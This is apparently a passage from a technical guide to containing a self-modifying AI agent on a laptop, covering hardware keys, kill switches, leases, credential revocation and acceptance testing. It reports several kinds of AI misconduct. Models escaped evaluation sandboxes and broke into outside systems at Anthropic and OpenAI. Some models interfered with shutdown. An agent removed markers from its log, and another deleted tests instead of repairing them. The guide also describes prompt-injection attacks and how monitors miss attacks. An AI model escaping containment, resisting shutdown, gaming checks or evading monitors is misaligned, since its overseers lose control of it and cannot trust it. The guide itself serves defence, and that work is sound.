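In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes such keys for agents, based on the passkeys people use to log in to websites. The proposal responds to incidents in which attackers stole credentials that worked from any machine. In one 2025 incident, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers.

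The authenticator is a separate program that runs outside the agent's account and has a different hardware key for each service. Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. A request then works like this:

1. The agent asks to perform an action, such as publishing a package.
2. The agent's runtime supplies the service's address from the live connection, so injected text can't obtain a signature for a different site.
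3. The authenticator compares the action with the mandate. If the action needs fresh approval, it sends a summary to the person's phone.
4. The authenticator signs the action, a random challenge from the service and a counter that rises with every signature.
5. The service checks all this and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

The counter helps expose copied keys. Suppose a thief copies a key when the counter is at 40 and then signs request 41. When the original agent also sends 41, the service detects that the counter hasn't risen and revokes the key. This check matters most for keys stored in software, because a hardware key should be impossible to copy.

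Services can set rules according to three assurance levels:

| Level | Protection of the key | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code | Confidential machines in the cloud |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | Laptops |
| AL1 | The system's key store, without hardware isolation | Simpler devices and cloud services |

Ganesan puts ordinary software keys at a separate level, AL0, below these three. A package registry could, for example, require AL2 and a person's approval before it accepts a new release. If a task moves from the laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key and a mandate no wider than the original.

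Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design, so there are no measurements of its security, speed or ease of use. In the paper, Ganesan compares the design with five past incidents and expects that it would have blocked three and contained the other two, but this hasn't been tested.

The design also relies on the runtime to supply the service's address, but a self-modifying agent may be able to edit the runtime. On the laptop, the module's network proxy should supply the address instead. Most desktop operating systems also can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator checks that it started the requesting program, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check.

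### Who can ask the hardware to sign

An attacker can't copy a hardware key but may still persuade the agent to use it. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) measured how well extra checks prevent this. They gave agents documents to sign and placed malicious instructions in the text the agents read, either to sign the wrong document or to reveal the private key.

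Across three models, 18.1% of the attacks succeeded without the checks, and none of 144 succeeded with them. Moving the key from an ordinary file to the keystore reduced the share of attempts in which agents revealed it from 22.2% to zero, because there was no longer a file to read. However, attacks that substituted another document succeeded 22.2% of the time even with the key in the keystore, because the keystore signed whatever the agent requested.

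The most dependable remedy was for the operator to record the document's hash before the agent read any outside text. The system then refused to sign any other document. This isn't possible if the agent has yet to write the document, so a person had to approve those signatures. A language model that compared each request with the user's instructions was less reliable. When the attacker's document had a plausible name, the model failed to block it in all 60 trials.

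Sambrook and Sovio ran the attack tests on a keystore emulated in software and used a real TPM only to test compatibility and speed. The TPM took about 341 milliseconds to make a signature, compared with about 1 millisecond for the emulator. With 20 agents signing at once, 67 of 100 calls failed, all because the agents' permission to sign expired while they waited in the queue. The delay wouldn't matter for a single laptop agent that signs a few changes a day.

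### Locking a model to hardware

If the agent uses a local model, the owner may also want to stop a copy of the weights from working elsewhere. Clifford and Saravanan (2024) proposed ways to make a model unusable, or at least inefficient, on unauthorised hardware in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues divided these into hard and soft locks in a 2025 poster with the same title.

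A hard lock transforms the weights with a key derived from the hardware. The lock's strength depends on how hard that key is to guess, measured in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

| Fingerprint | Entropy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles that a graphics processor needs for certain operations | Under 20 bits | Too few possible keys |
| Exact rounding errors in its arithmetic | Unknown | Needs a large experiment to estimate |
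| State of certain memory cells when power comes on | Over 256 bits | Needs firmware support that doesn't yet exist |

For a small image model, trying every key would take an estimated 1.3 × 2^*b* seconds with the best transformation, where *b* is the key's entropy in bits. At 20 bits this is about 16 days, so the clock fingerprint would delay a thief but not stop one. At 256 bits, the search is impossible in practice.

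A soft lock trains the model to work well only in an approved configuration, such as a particular number format. In one test, an image model was 94% accurate in the approved configuration and about 10% accurate in another, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. But in another test, the lock reduced accuracy to 47% even in the approved configuration. A thief can also imitate the approved configuration in software. This roughly halved one language model's speed, which many thieves would accept.

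Later work has produced stronger results, but not yet a practical lock for an agent running on a laptop. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a model to need a signal from a private hardware device. A small image model was 94.13% accurate with the signal and 6.02% accurate without it, which is below chance because training taught the model to give wrong answers when the signal is missing. *LLA* (2025) locks generative models without retraining them, but it requires a processor with extra circuits and a key.

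Fine-tuning is a particular problem for agents that adapt, because it changes the weights and so weakens earlier locks (*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, 2025). That paper's method keeps a small set of essential weights inside protected hardware and adapts only those, but the paper leaves large language models to future work.

Companies can also tie a model to hardware more directly. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes encrypted weights that a processor decrypts only inside a verified protected area, and chips with the weights built into the silicon. The built-in weights can't be changed, but a self-modifying agent usually edits only its harness, so it could still improve.

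### What binding can't prevent

No one seems to have published a test of machine binding on a live self-modifying agent, though a company may have run one privately. The main limits are still clear from how the mechanisms work.

A TPM can't take back a secret after releasing it. If an attacker copies a password from the module's memory, the password keeps working until the owner cancels it at the service that accepts it, even if the TPM no longer unseals it. If the attacker copies the agent's decrypted memory, the owner has no way to cancel that copy.

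Binding also misses unmeasured changes. The boot registers record what the laptop started, so they stay the same if an attacker takes over the running kernel an hour later, and a new attestation would still show the approved values. Making the agent depend on a lease that needs frequent attestation doesn't solve this by itself, because each check reads the same registers. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting the agent's behaviour instead, by checking whether its observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do. This could reveal some attacks that leave the registers unchanged, but only if the monitor captures the relevant actions and the rules describe the job well.

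Finally, binding can't stop a copy that needs none of the bound keys. Anyone can download the harness for an agent like OpenClaw, and a copy with a different model and new credentials could run on another computer without the laptop's TPM. It could use any files and instructions that had already left the laptop unencrypted, though it couldn't open the sealed memory or use the laptop's hardware keys. To prevent such a copy, the owner has to rely on limits on what the agent can read and send.

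If a virtual machine uses a software TPM, the TPM's keys are normally stored in a file, so someone who copies the whole virtual machine may also copy the keys meant to bind it. If the laptop agent runs in a virtual machine, the launcher should therefore run outside it and seal the agent's secrets with the laptop's own TPM.

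## Stopping the agent

Machine binding can keep an agent from starting on the wrong computer. The owner also needs a way to stop an agent already running on the right one, for example if it is deleting the wrong files or she suspects prompt injection. A kill switch is any mechanism that ends the agent's activity, whether a person or a program triggers it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that a powerful AI system can run across many computers, so unplugging one may not stop it. Even an agent on one laptop can leave activity in several places.

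### What has to end

Closing the agent's window may end only one process. The rest can carry on:

| What may continue | Why it survives | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Main process | It can ignore a polite request to exit | A kill signal from the kernel |
| Child processes | They don't depend on their parent | Killing the whole control group |
| Scheduled jobs and containers | Another service runs them | Removing the jobs and stopping the containers |
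| Remote sessions | The program runs on another computer | Ending it there |
| Credentials | A copy works from anywhere | Revoking them at the service that accepts them |

The laptop's policy already rules out much of this. The agent's account can't create scheduled jobs, the proxy blocks remote logins, and the module holds the real credentials. But owners add exceptions over time, so the stop procedure should cover every row.

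### Killing the whole control group

The simplest stop program finds the agent's main process and kills it. On Linux, the children of a dead process normally keep running under a new parent, so the process tree no longer shows that the agent started them.

The stop program could instead list all the agent's descendants and kill each one, but the list may be out of date by then. Suppose 20 milliseconds pass between listing the processes and killing them, and a faulty script starts a copy of itself and exits every 10 milliseconds. By the time the program sends the kill signals, every copy on the list has exited and a newer one is running.

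A control group is more reliable because each new process joins its parent's group and stays there after the parent exits. A process can leave only if it has write access to the files that manage the groups, which the agent's account should not have. Linux 5.14 and later can kill a group and its subgroups in one operation, which also kills any processes started while it runs. No program can ignore the signal it sends, although a process waiting for a faulty disk may not exit until the wait ends.

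This method misses containers and anything else that another service started for the agent. If the agent runs in a virtual machine with its own Docker daemon, the module can shut down the whole virtual machine from outside.

### The order of a stop

Suppose the user has asked the agent to repair some failing tests and notices that it is deleting them instead. She tells the module to stop it, and the module works through these steps:

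1. **Freeze the control group.** The kernel pauses every process in the group. The deletions stop, but the contents of the processes' memory remain.
2. **Close the network.** The proxy drops the agent's connections and refuses new ones. This also cuts off any program that is outside the group but still uses the proxy.
3. **Save the evidence.** The module copies the session history, the list of processes and their open files to a place the agent can't write, along with the logs from the proxy and the update broker. If the user suspects an attack, it also copies the processes' memory, which the next step destroys.
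4. **Kill the group.** The module first tells the system service not to restart the agent, since the service might otherwise treat the stop as a crash.
5. **End activity elsewhere.** The module stops any containers and removes any scheduled jobs. The user ends remote sessions on the computers where they are running.
6. **Revoke credentials.** The user cancels any that the agent could have read or copied.
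7. **Check unfinished work.** The user decides what to keep before anyone starts the agent again.

If she thinks a credential has leaked, she should revoke it right after the second step, because a thief could otherwise use it while the module is still collecting evidence.

For an ordinary mistake, the module can give the agent ten seconds to finish writing its files before freezing the group. It shouldn't do this when prompt injection is likely, because the agent could use the ten seconds to do more damage.

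The seventh step can take the longest. A sudden stop may leave a half-written file, a partly installed package, or a version-control lock file that blocks further commits. If YoloFS or Sandlock was holding the agent's changes, the user can review them and discard the bad ones. Otherwise, she has to compare the project with its last commit or backup.

Requests to other services need more care. The proxy's log may show that the agent sent a request but received no reply, so the user can't tell from the log whether the service carried it out. If the request was a payment, repeating it could charge the customer twice, so the user should check with the service first. Before restarting the agent, she should also check its memory in case the cause of the trouble is there.

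### Stop commands and leases

A stop command works quickly if it arrives. But if the laptop has lost its connection or an attacker is blocking messages, a command from another device may never reach the module, and the agent keeps running. A lease instead gives the agent permission to run for a limited time, and the module stops it unless a trusted party renews that permission.

Suppose a server run by the user's employer grants 60-second leases. The module requests a new one every 20 seconds and, if it gets no response, retries every second.

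| Seconds since the last renewal | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The server renews the lease |
| 5 | The employer withdraws permission |
| 20 | The module asks for a renewal, and the server refuses |
| 60 | The old lease expires, and the module stops the agent |

Here the agent can act for 40 seconds after the refusal. It can never act for more than 60 seconds after a refusal, because no lease lasts longer than that. The module could also stop the agent as soon as it receives the refusal, but the 60-second limit holds even if the refusal never arrives.

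The same rule stops an honest agent when the server breaks down. An outage of less than about 40 seconds does not stop the agent, because the module requests each renewal with 40 seconds left. An outage of more than 60 seconds always stops it, and one of intermediate length may stop it, depending on when the outage starts.

A longer lease causes fewer false stops but gives a misbehaving agent more time. Suppose the server has 30 outages a year that last over a minute, of which four last over ten minutes and one lasts over an hour:

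| Length of lease | Longest time the agent can act after a refusal | Outages a year that outlast the lease |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 |

The module can make false stops less disruptive by freezing the agent when the lease expires and killing it only if, say, 15 minutes pass without a renewal. After a short outage, an honest agent then continues from where it stopped, though some of its network connections may have timed out. The user still can't work with the agent on a train without a connection, even if the agent uses a local model.

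A lease limits how long the agent can act, but not how much damage it can do in that time. An agent can delete a project in under a second. The file and network limits therefore have to contain the damage until the lease runs out.

The module must time the lease with a clock that the agent can't set and that keeps counting while the laptop sleeps. It should freeze the agent before the laptop sleeps. Otherwise the agent could resume with an expired lease and act briefly before the module checks it.

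The module can enforce the lease only while it is working. The system service can stop the agent if the module crashes, but an attacker who controls the laptop's kernel could disable both. Outside services can enforce their own leases by issuing credentials that expire after a few minutes. The attacker could still misuse the laptop but would soon lose access to those services.

Most owners would benefit from both a stop command and a lease. The command handles trouble that somebody notices, and the lease covers cases where the command can't get through.

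Neither helps if nobody notices anything wrong, because the server will keep renewing the lease. Anthropic tested an automated monitor against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in all ten. OpenAI has applied some of the logic of a lease to its alarms, so that a pause doesn't require proof of danger. When a monitor reports dangerous behaviour, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

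### When the host doesn't match

Either design can use the evidence from machine binding. Sealing handles a mismatch at start-up. If a remote verifier finds a mismatch while the agent is running, it can send a stop command.

With a lease, the server requires fresh attestation before each renewal and refuses to renew if the laptop isn't in an approved state. A copy of the agent on another computer never gets a lease, but this stops the copy only if it needs the module or services that require a lease.

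A mismatch should stop the agent but not erase anything, since most mismatches come from harmless updates. The owner can then approve the new configuration or investigate it with the evidence intact.

### Revoking credentials

A copied credential keeps working until the service that accepts it revokes it. Products that handle revocation differ in speed and precision.

An administrator who revokes all of a user's credentials to stop an agent may also lock the user out of her own work. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes how organisations can now revoke a single type of credential for a particular user. If the agent uses an access token and the user relies on SSH keys, an administrator can revoke the token and leave the keys active.

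Revocation may also take time to work. In software from the search company Elastic, revoked access tokens stop working the next time they are validated, according to Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*. If a service validated tokens only once an hour, a revoked token could keep working for almost an hour.

The identity-management company Okta has a manual kill switch for agents. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but Okta warns that existing ones remain valid until they expire unless somebody revokes them separately.

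Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which it claims lets an operator halt a single request, session, agent or entire customer account. A soft stop lets current work finish, while a hard stop cuts the agent's traffic at once. The company also claims that the product instantly revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its credentials, and that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it".

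MuleSoft's product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a more limited mechanism. Agents reach their models through proxies, which read each agent's identity from a signed token. A detection policy flags an agent's suspicious behaviour, a person reviews it, and the proxies then block that agent's identity. The documentation doesn't mention revoking tokens.

The block works only at proxies where an administrator has installed the policy, and only on customer-managed gateways. It requires an exact identity match, so an agent with a second identity could presumably continue under that one. A script the agent has already started can also keep running, because it doesn't need the model.

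MuleSoft also claims that an operator can return a stopped agent to its exact state before the stop. This makes it easier to stop an agent on suspicion, since a false alarm does little harm. Restoring the agent can't reverse emails it has already sent or payments it has already made.

The laptop's proxy can do much the same on a small scale, because it adds the model's key to each request. If it stops adding the key, the agent can't use the model. The module still has to kill the control group to end programs already running.

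### Chips that need an operating licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes putting a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date software and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either is missing, the module would stop the chip from working.

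The main aim was to enforce export controls. If someone smuggled a chip to a country where its sale was forbidden, the licensing authority could stop renewing the licence. Many chips already have some of the necessary features, but most commercial versions can't withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix these shortcomings.

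*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding licences to AI chips through a firmware update, which could reach some existing chips within a year if they have the right security features. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes programmable rules on the chip, which could require a licence only for certain computations.

Since then, the United States has moved more towards tracking chips than switching them off. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a version of the bill under which the Commerce Department would have assessed further mechanisms, including a kill switch. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Michigan congressman Huizenga offered in June, does not direct the department to require a kill switch.

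In December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

Days earlier, Nvidia had told specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps locate their chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 processors and collects data in read-only form. It can therefore help find a diverted chip, but the article describes no way for Nvidia to use it to turn one off.

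A chip licence would be a crude way to stop a single agent. A chip in a data centre may serve many customers, who would all lose service if its licence expired. The harness on the laptop would also keep running and could connect to a model elsewhere. Licences make more sense for stopping large, unauthorised uses of computing power.

### Whether the agent has a reason to leave the switch alone

An agent that wanted to keep running might try to get around any of these mechanisms. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a simple model of when an agent would prefer to let a person decide whether to switch it off.

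Suppose the agent is considering an action that it believes has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. The agent wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know which outcome it will be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. If she knows the true value, she allows a good action and switches the agent off before a bad one. The expected values are:

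- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the person improves the expected outcome by 4, because the person prevents a loss of 10 that would otherwise occur with a probability of 0.4. The agent has a reason to leave the switch working because the person has information it lacks.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the agent becomes more certain that the action is good. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p*, so deferring gains 10(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.95 the gain is 0.5, and at *p* = 1 it is zero. If waiting for an answer reduces the payoff by 1, the agent does better to act whenever *p* is above 0.9.

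The advantage also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*.

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Defer to a person who is always right | Defer to a person who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

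For an action that is more likely to be good than bad, deferring is better only if *e* < 1 − *p*, meaning the person is less likely to make a mistake than the agent is to be wrong about the action. This result is awkward for very capable agents, which may be confident and have good reason to doubt a tired reviewer.

If a person allowed every good action but blocked bad ones only as often as Anthropic's testers did (13.6%), deferring would be worth about 2.5 in the original example. That is barely more than the 2 for acting, so even a small delay would make acting the better choice.

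The more serious limitation is that the game assumes the agent wants what the person wants. An agent controlled by injected text may follow the attacker's aim instead. If the attacker gains 10 from the action whether it helps or harms the user, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth only 6, because the user would sometimes stop the action. An agent that is sure of a wrong goal has the same reason to avoid the switch.

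#### Which agents would rewrite their own goals

A self-modifying agent might also change what it wants. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied idealised agents whose actions can change their future behaviour or their utility function, the rule that scores outcomes. Whether such an agent does so depends on how it values the future:

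| Type of agent | Rule it uses to score the future | Whose future choices it expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The rule it will have then | Either its present self's or its changed self's | It has a reason to change its goal |
| Ignorant | Its present rule | Its present self's | It is indifferent and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present rule | Its changed self's | It avoids harmful changes |

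One example is a chess program that finds a bug it can use to replace its goal with a rule that always gives the maximum score of 1. Suppose it wins half its games, a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its expected total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

For a hedonistic agent, changing its goal raises the total to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so it makes the change and no longer has any reason to win. A realistic agent judges the result by its present goal. If it would stop trying after the change and win only a tenth of its games, the future is worth about 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so it leaves its goal alone. An ignorant agent doesn't consider that the change would affect its play, so both options look the same to it.

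Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy a realistic agent adopts remains optimal by its original goal, at least in the situations it reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code. The proof assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and knows the consequences of its changes. It also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its goal but falsifies the information its score depends on. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers from its log did something close to this.

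The realistic agent judges changes by its current goal. This keeps it from corrupting that goal, but it is a serious drawback for a kill switch. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal and later try to correct it, the agent will resist because the correction looks bad by its current goal. A shutdown that prevents it from reaching that goal would look bad for the same reason.

Nobody knows how closely a language model resembles any of these idealised agents. In published tests, models have usually allowed a shutdown, but some have interfered with it even when explicitly told not to. The laptop's owner should therefore keep the switch, the lease and the credentials outside the agent's account, so that stopping the agent never requires its cooperation.

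## Testing the module before relying on it

The laptop agent's security module now depends on accounts, kernel rules, a proxy, a TPM policy and a stop procedure. A mistake in any of these could leave a gap that the owner doesn't notice for months, so she should test the finished setup before giving the agent real work.

Every protection needs two tests, one with an action it must block and one with an action it must allow. A module that blocked everything would pass every test of the first kind, but the user would soon turn it off.

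### An acceptance test for the laptop agent

| Action | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to change a core file and its memory file directly, with its file editor and from a shell | The kernel refuses every attempt | The files' hashes are the same as before |
| The agent asks the update broker to record a fact the user has just stated | The fact appears in memory | The broker's log shows the request and its source |
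| The agent tries to read a decoy key in the user's home directory | The kernel refuses | The decoy's text appears nowhere in the session history |
| The agent reads and edits a project file | Both succeed | Version control shows the edit |
| The agent tries to reach an unlisted test server, directly and through the proxy | Neither attempt gets through | The test server's own log is empty |
| The agent downloads a package from the approved registry | The download succeeds | The proxy's log shows it |
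| The owner kills the module while the agent is working | The agent stops and can't start again | The agent's control group is empty |
| The owner restarts the module | The agent starts normally | The launcher's log shows that every check passed |
| The owner installs a planned kernel update | The agent starts without the recovery key | The TPM releases the sealed key |
| The owner starts the laptop with a kernel nobody has approved | The agent doesn't start, and its data stays intact | The TPM withholds the key, then releases it under the approved kernel |
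| The user stops the agent while a test script keeps starting copies of itself | Every copy ends, and the user's other programs continue | The control group is empty, and the proxy's log shows no later requests |
| The owner blocks a 60-second lease server for 30 seconds, then for 70 | The agent survives the first outage but not the second | The module's log shows the times |
| The agent tries to delete a backup | The kernel refuses | The backup is still there |
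| The owner plants a false memory entry and restores the previous version | The entry disappears, and the agent works | The restored file's hash matches the backup |

The agent's actions have to run under its own account, with all the launcher's restrictions in place, because the same commands typed in the owner's terminal would test her permissions instead of the agent's. For the first row, she can use the six operations that Chen and colleagues tried on a memory file.

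Evidence that the module works should come from outside the agent wherever possible. Each test of a forbidden action also needs a comparison that should succeed. For example, if the test server is switched off, the agent's connection fails and the proxy seems to have blocked it. The owner can rule this out by first connecting to the server from her own account.

A test that couldn't run should count as a failure. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of software agents, follows this rule. If isolation is unavailable, the run records an isolation failure and doesn't continue with an unprotected agent. After an earlier leak, its developers stopped relying on a recorded value of zero contamination and now audit the boundary in two ways.

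*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on, so the owner shouldn't average the test results. If the laptop passes every test except the stop test, she can still say that the agent can't read her key, but not that she can end a runaway session.

### How much a clean result shows

Most rows test fixed rules. The kernel handles identical requests the same way, so the owner learns almost nothing more by repeating a refused write 300 times. Repetition is useful when the outcome varies, such as when measuring how often the agent obeys malicious text in a web page.

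Suppose she runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)^300.

If the failure rate *p* is 1%, the probability of 300 clean trials is about 0.049. A higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians give about 1% as the upper 95% confidence bound. For *n* clean trials the bound is approximately 3/*n*, so reducing it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

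At a rate equal to the 1% bound, an agent that read 100 malicious pages would still have about a 63% chance of obeying at least one of them.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. Trajectory Labs recorded no successful prompt injections against the Claude models in 720 attempts per model, with ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always turned out alike, there would in effect be only 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4%.

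Published failure rates of 0% are often hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results from several AI companies. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, while another counted challenges that the model could attempt up to 30 times each. A 0% rate reported without the number of trials or a rounding rule might not mean that no failures occurred. The owner should record how many trials she ran, how she chose them and what she counted as a failure.

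#### An agent that searches for the gap

More seriously, an agent trying to bypass the module doesn't choose its attempts at random. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to request a forbidden file, and the module blocks all but one. A tester who tries 300 of them at random has a 3% chance of finding the gap. She would usually find nothing and correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of the routes are open. But an agent that tries every route will find the gap, and an agent that has read the policy might try it first.

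*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers succeeded about half the time against eight prompt injection defences when they adapted their text to the defence. Fixed attacks would probably have made the same defences look better.

Running more trials doesn't necessarily make a test more informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if harm is rare enough relative to the number of trials the tester can run, finding no harm isn't informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. If a model detects that it is being tested and follows one strategy throughout, the trials are no longer independent, and together they may reveal little more than that one choice. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates bounds for tasks with several steps, but warns that such bounds depend on assumptions the audits don't test.

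For the laptop, it therefore makes sense to repeat tests less and vary them more. The owner can also ask the agent's own model to look for gaps, as Anthropic now advises the organisations that test its models. Anthropic recommends doing this under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should stop and report as soon as it succeeds. The owner can run this test on a copy of the set-up in a virtual machine that contains no private files. If the model reports no gaps, there may still be some that it missed or didn't report.

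### Sandbox test suites

An owner doesn't have to invent all her tests. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, wrote 51 tests for Linux systems that run code from language models:

| What the tests cover | Number |
|---|---|
| Exposed information about the system, directories and files | 19 |
| Changes to files and their permissions | 17 |
| Communication with outside services | 8 |
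| Dangerous operations, such as exhausting the disk or shutting down the machine | 7 |

When the suite ran on Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems, Dyff blocked all outside communication and all dangerous operations. However, code on the platform could read environment variables, including some that contained keys, so the team reviewed whether the code needed them. On a research laptop without a sandbox, all attempts to communicate and to restart or shut down the machine succeeded.

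In their tests on Dyff, Rabin and colleagues often avoided damage by checking whether the code had permission to do something instead of doing it. They also counted an action as denied if it didn't return the expected result, so a faulty test could look like a working protection. Running the tests on the unprotected laptop helps, because if an action succeeds there, its test works. The suite is written entirely in Python and doesn't cover every kind of attack. It also has no tests for the laptop's update broker, TPM or leases, so it can supplement the acceptance test but not replace it.

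SandboxEval tests the environment with fixed code. A later benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, tests whether an AI model can work out for itself how to escape a container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, found that escape is a real risk with current frontier models. The benchmark runs each container inside a virtual machine, so an escape during the test should do no harm.

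The benchmark covers only Docker and similar containers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) notes that no equivalent benchmark exists yet for several stronger kinds of isolation, including the microVM software Firecracker. The results give a laptop owner a reason not to rely on a container alone, but they don't show how much safer a microVM would be.

### Containment failures at Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that models had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. Both companies were testing how well the models could attack computer systems.

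#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment run by another company, Irregular. Anthropic assumed that the environment had no internet access and told the models so, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open. In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

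The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed them until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment would have revealed the open connection before the tests began.

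In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, the company wrote that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It made several changes:

- Testers should verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and keep the keys for the model outside it.
- A classifier watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
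- Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
- Testers should confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another route when the intended one is closed.

The third change responds to the incidents, in which the models often mistook real systems for part of the exercise because the prompt had ruled out internet access. The owner of a laptop agent should instruct it to use only the approved sites and have the proxy enforce that limit.

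Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside systems, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI ran its evaluations in containers that were meant to have no direct route to the internet. Agents could install software through an internal package service, which had outside access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated this sandbox, but agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

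An internal team saw agents reach the internet in late May, but the people who later handled the incident didn't know how serious this was. In early July, OpenAI fixed one flaw in the package service, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July.

Testing the repair by repeating the old attack would have given a clean result. The false assumption was that a container without a direct connection was isolated, even though it could reach a service that had one. OpenAI has since:

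- removed the package service from this environment and restricted other supporting services
- required virtual machines for high-risk code
- added a second layer of network controls, independent of the sandbox
- expanded its monitoring and begun using its own models to test the boundaries regularly

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its monitors after studying the incident.

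### How a personal laptop differs

The companies' tests were unusually likely to cause trouble because the models were trying to break into computers and ran without the safeguards of the released products. OpenAI's agents could also leave messages for one another and had far more time to reason than OpenAI offers its customers. A single agent repairing code on a laptop has much less reason to attack anything.

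In OpenAI's later tests, ChatGPT's harness and system prompt cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. The owner of a self-modifying agent shouldn't count on this reduction, because the agent can edit its harness and prompts.

In other ways, the laptop is in a worse position. It holds the user's private files, and her agent reads web pages that an attacker may have written. She has no security team to investigate an alarm at night, and she is less likely to discover an old incident by reviewing thousands of records.

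OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. On a laptop, a strict file or network policy can make an ordinary task just as impossible. The owner should give the agent one harmless task that the policy prevents it from finishing, and check whether it reports the problem or looks for a way around the policy.

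The laptop's proxy, like OpenAI's package service, connects a closed environment to the internet, so the acceptance test tries the forbidden connection both directly and through the proxy. If the owner adds another service that the agent can contact, she should also test what the agent can reach through it.

### When to test again

A passed test describes the laptop as it was that day. OpenAI concluded from its incident that checking a guarantee once isn't enough, because several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. Four events should prompt a retest:

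| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
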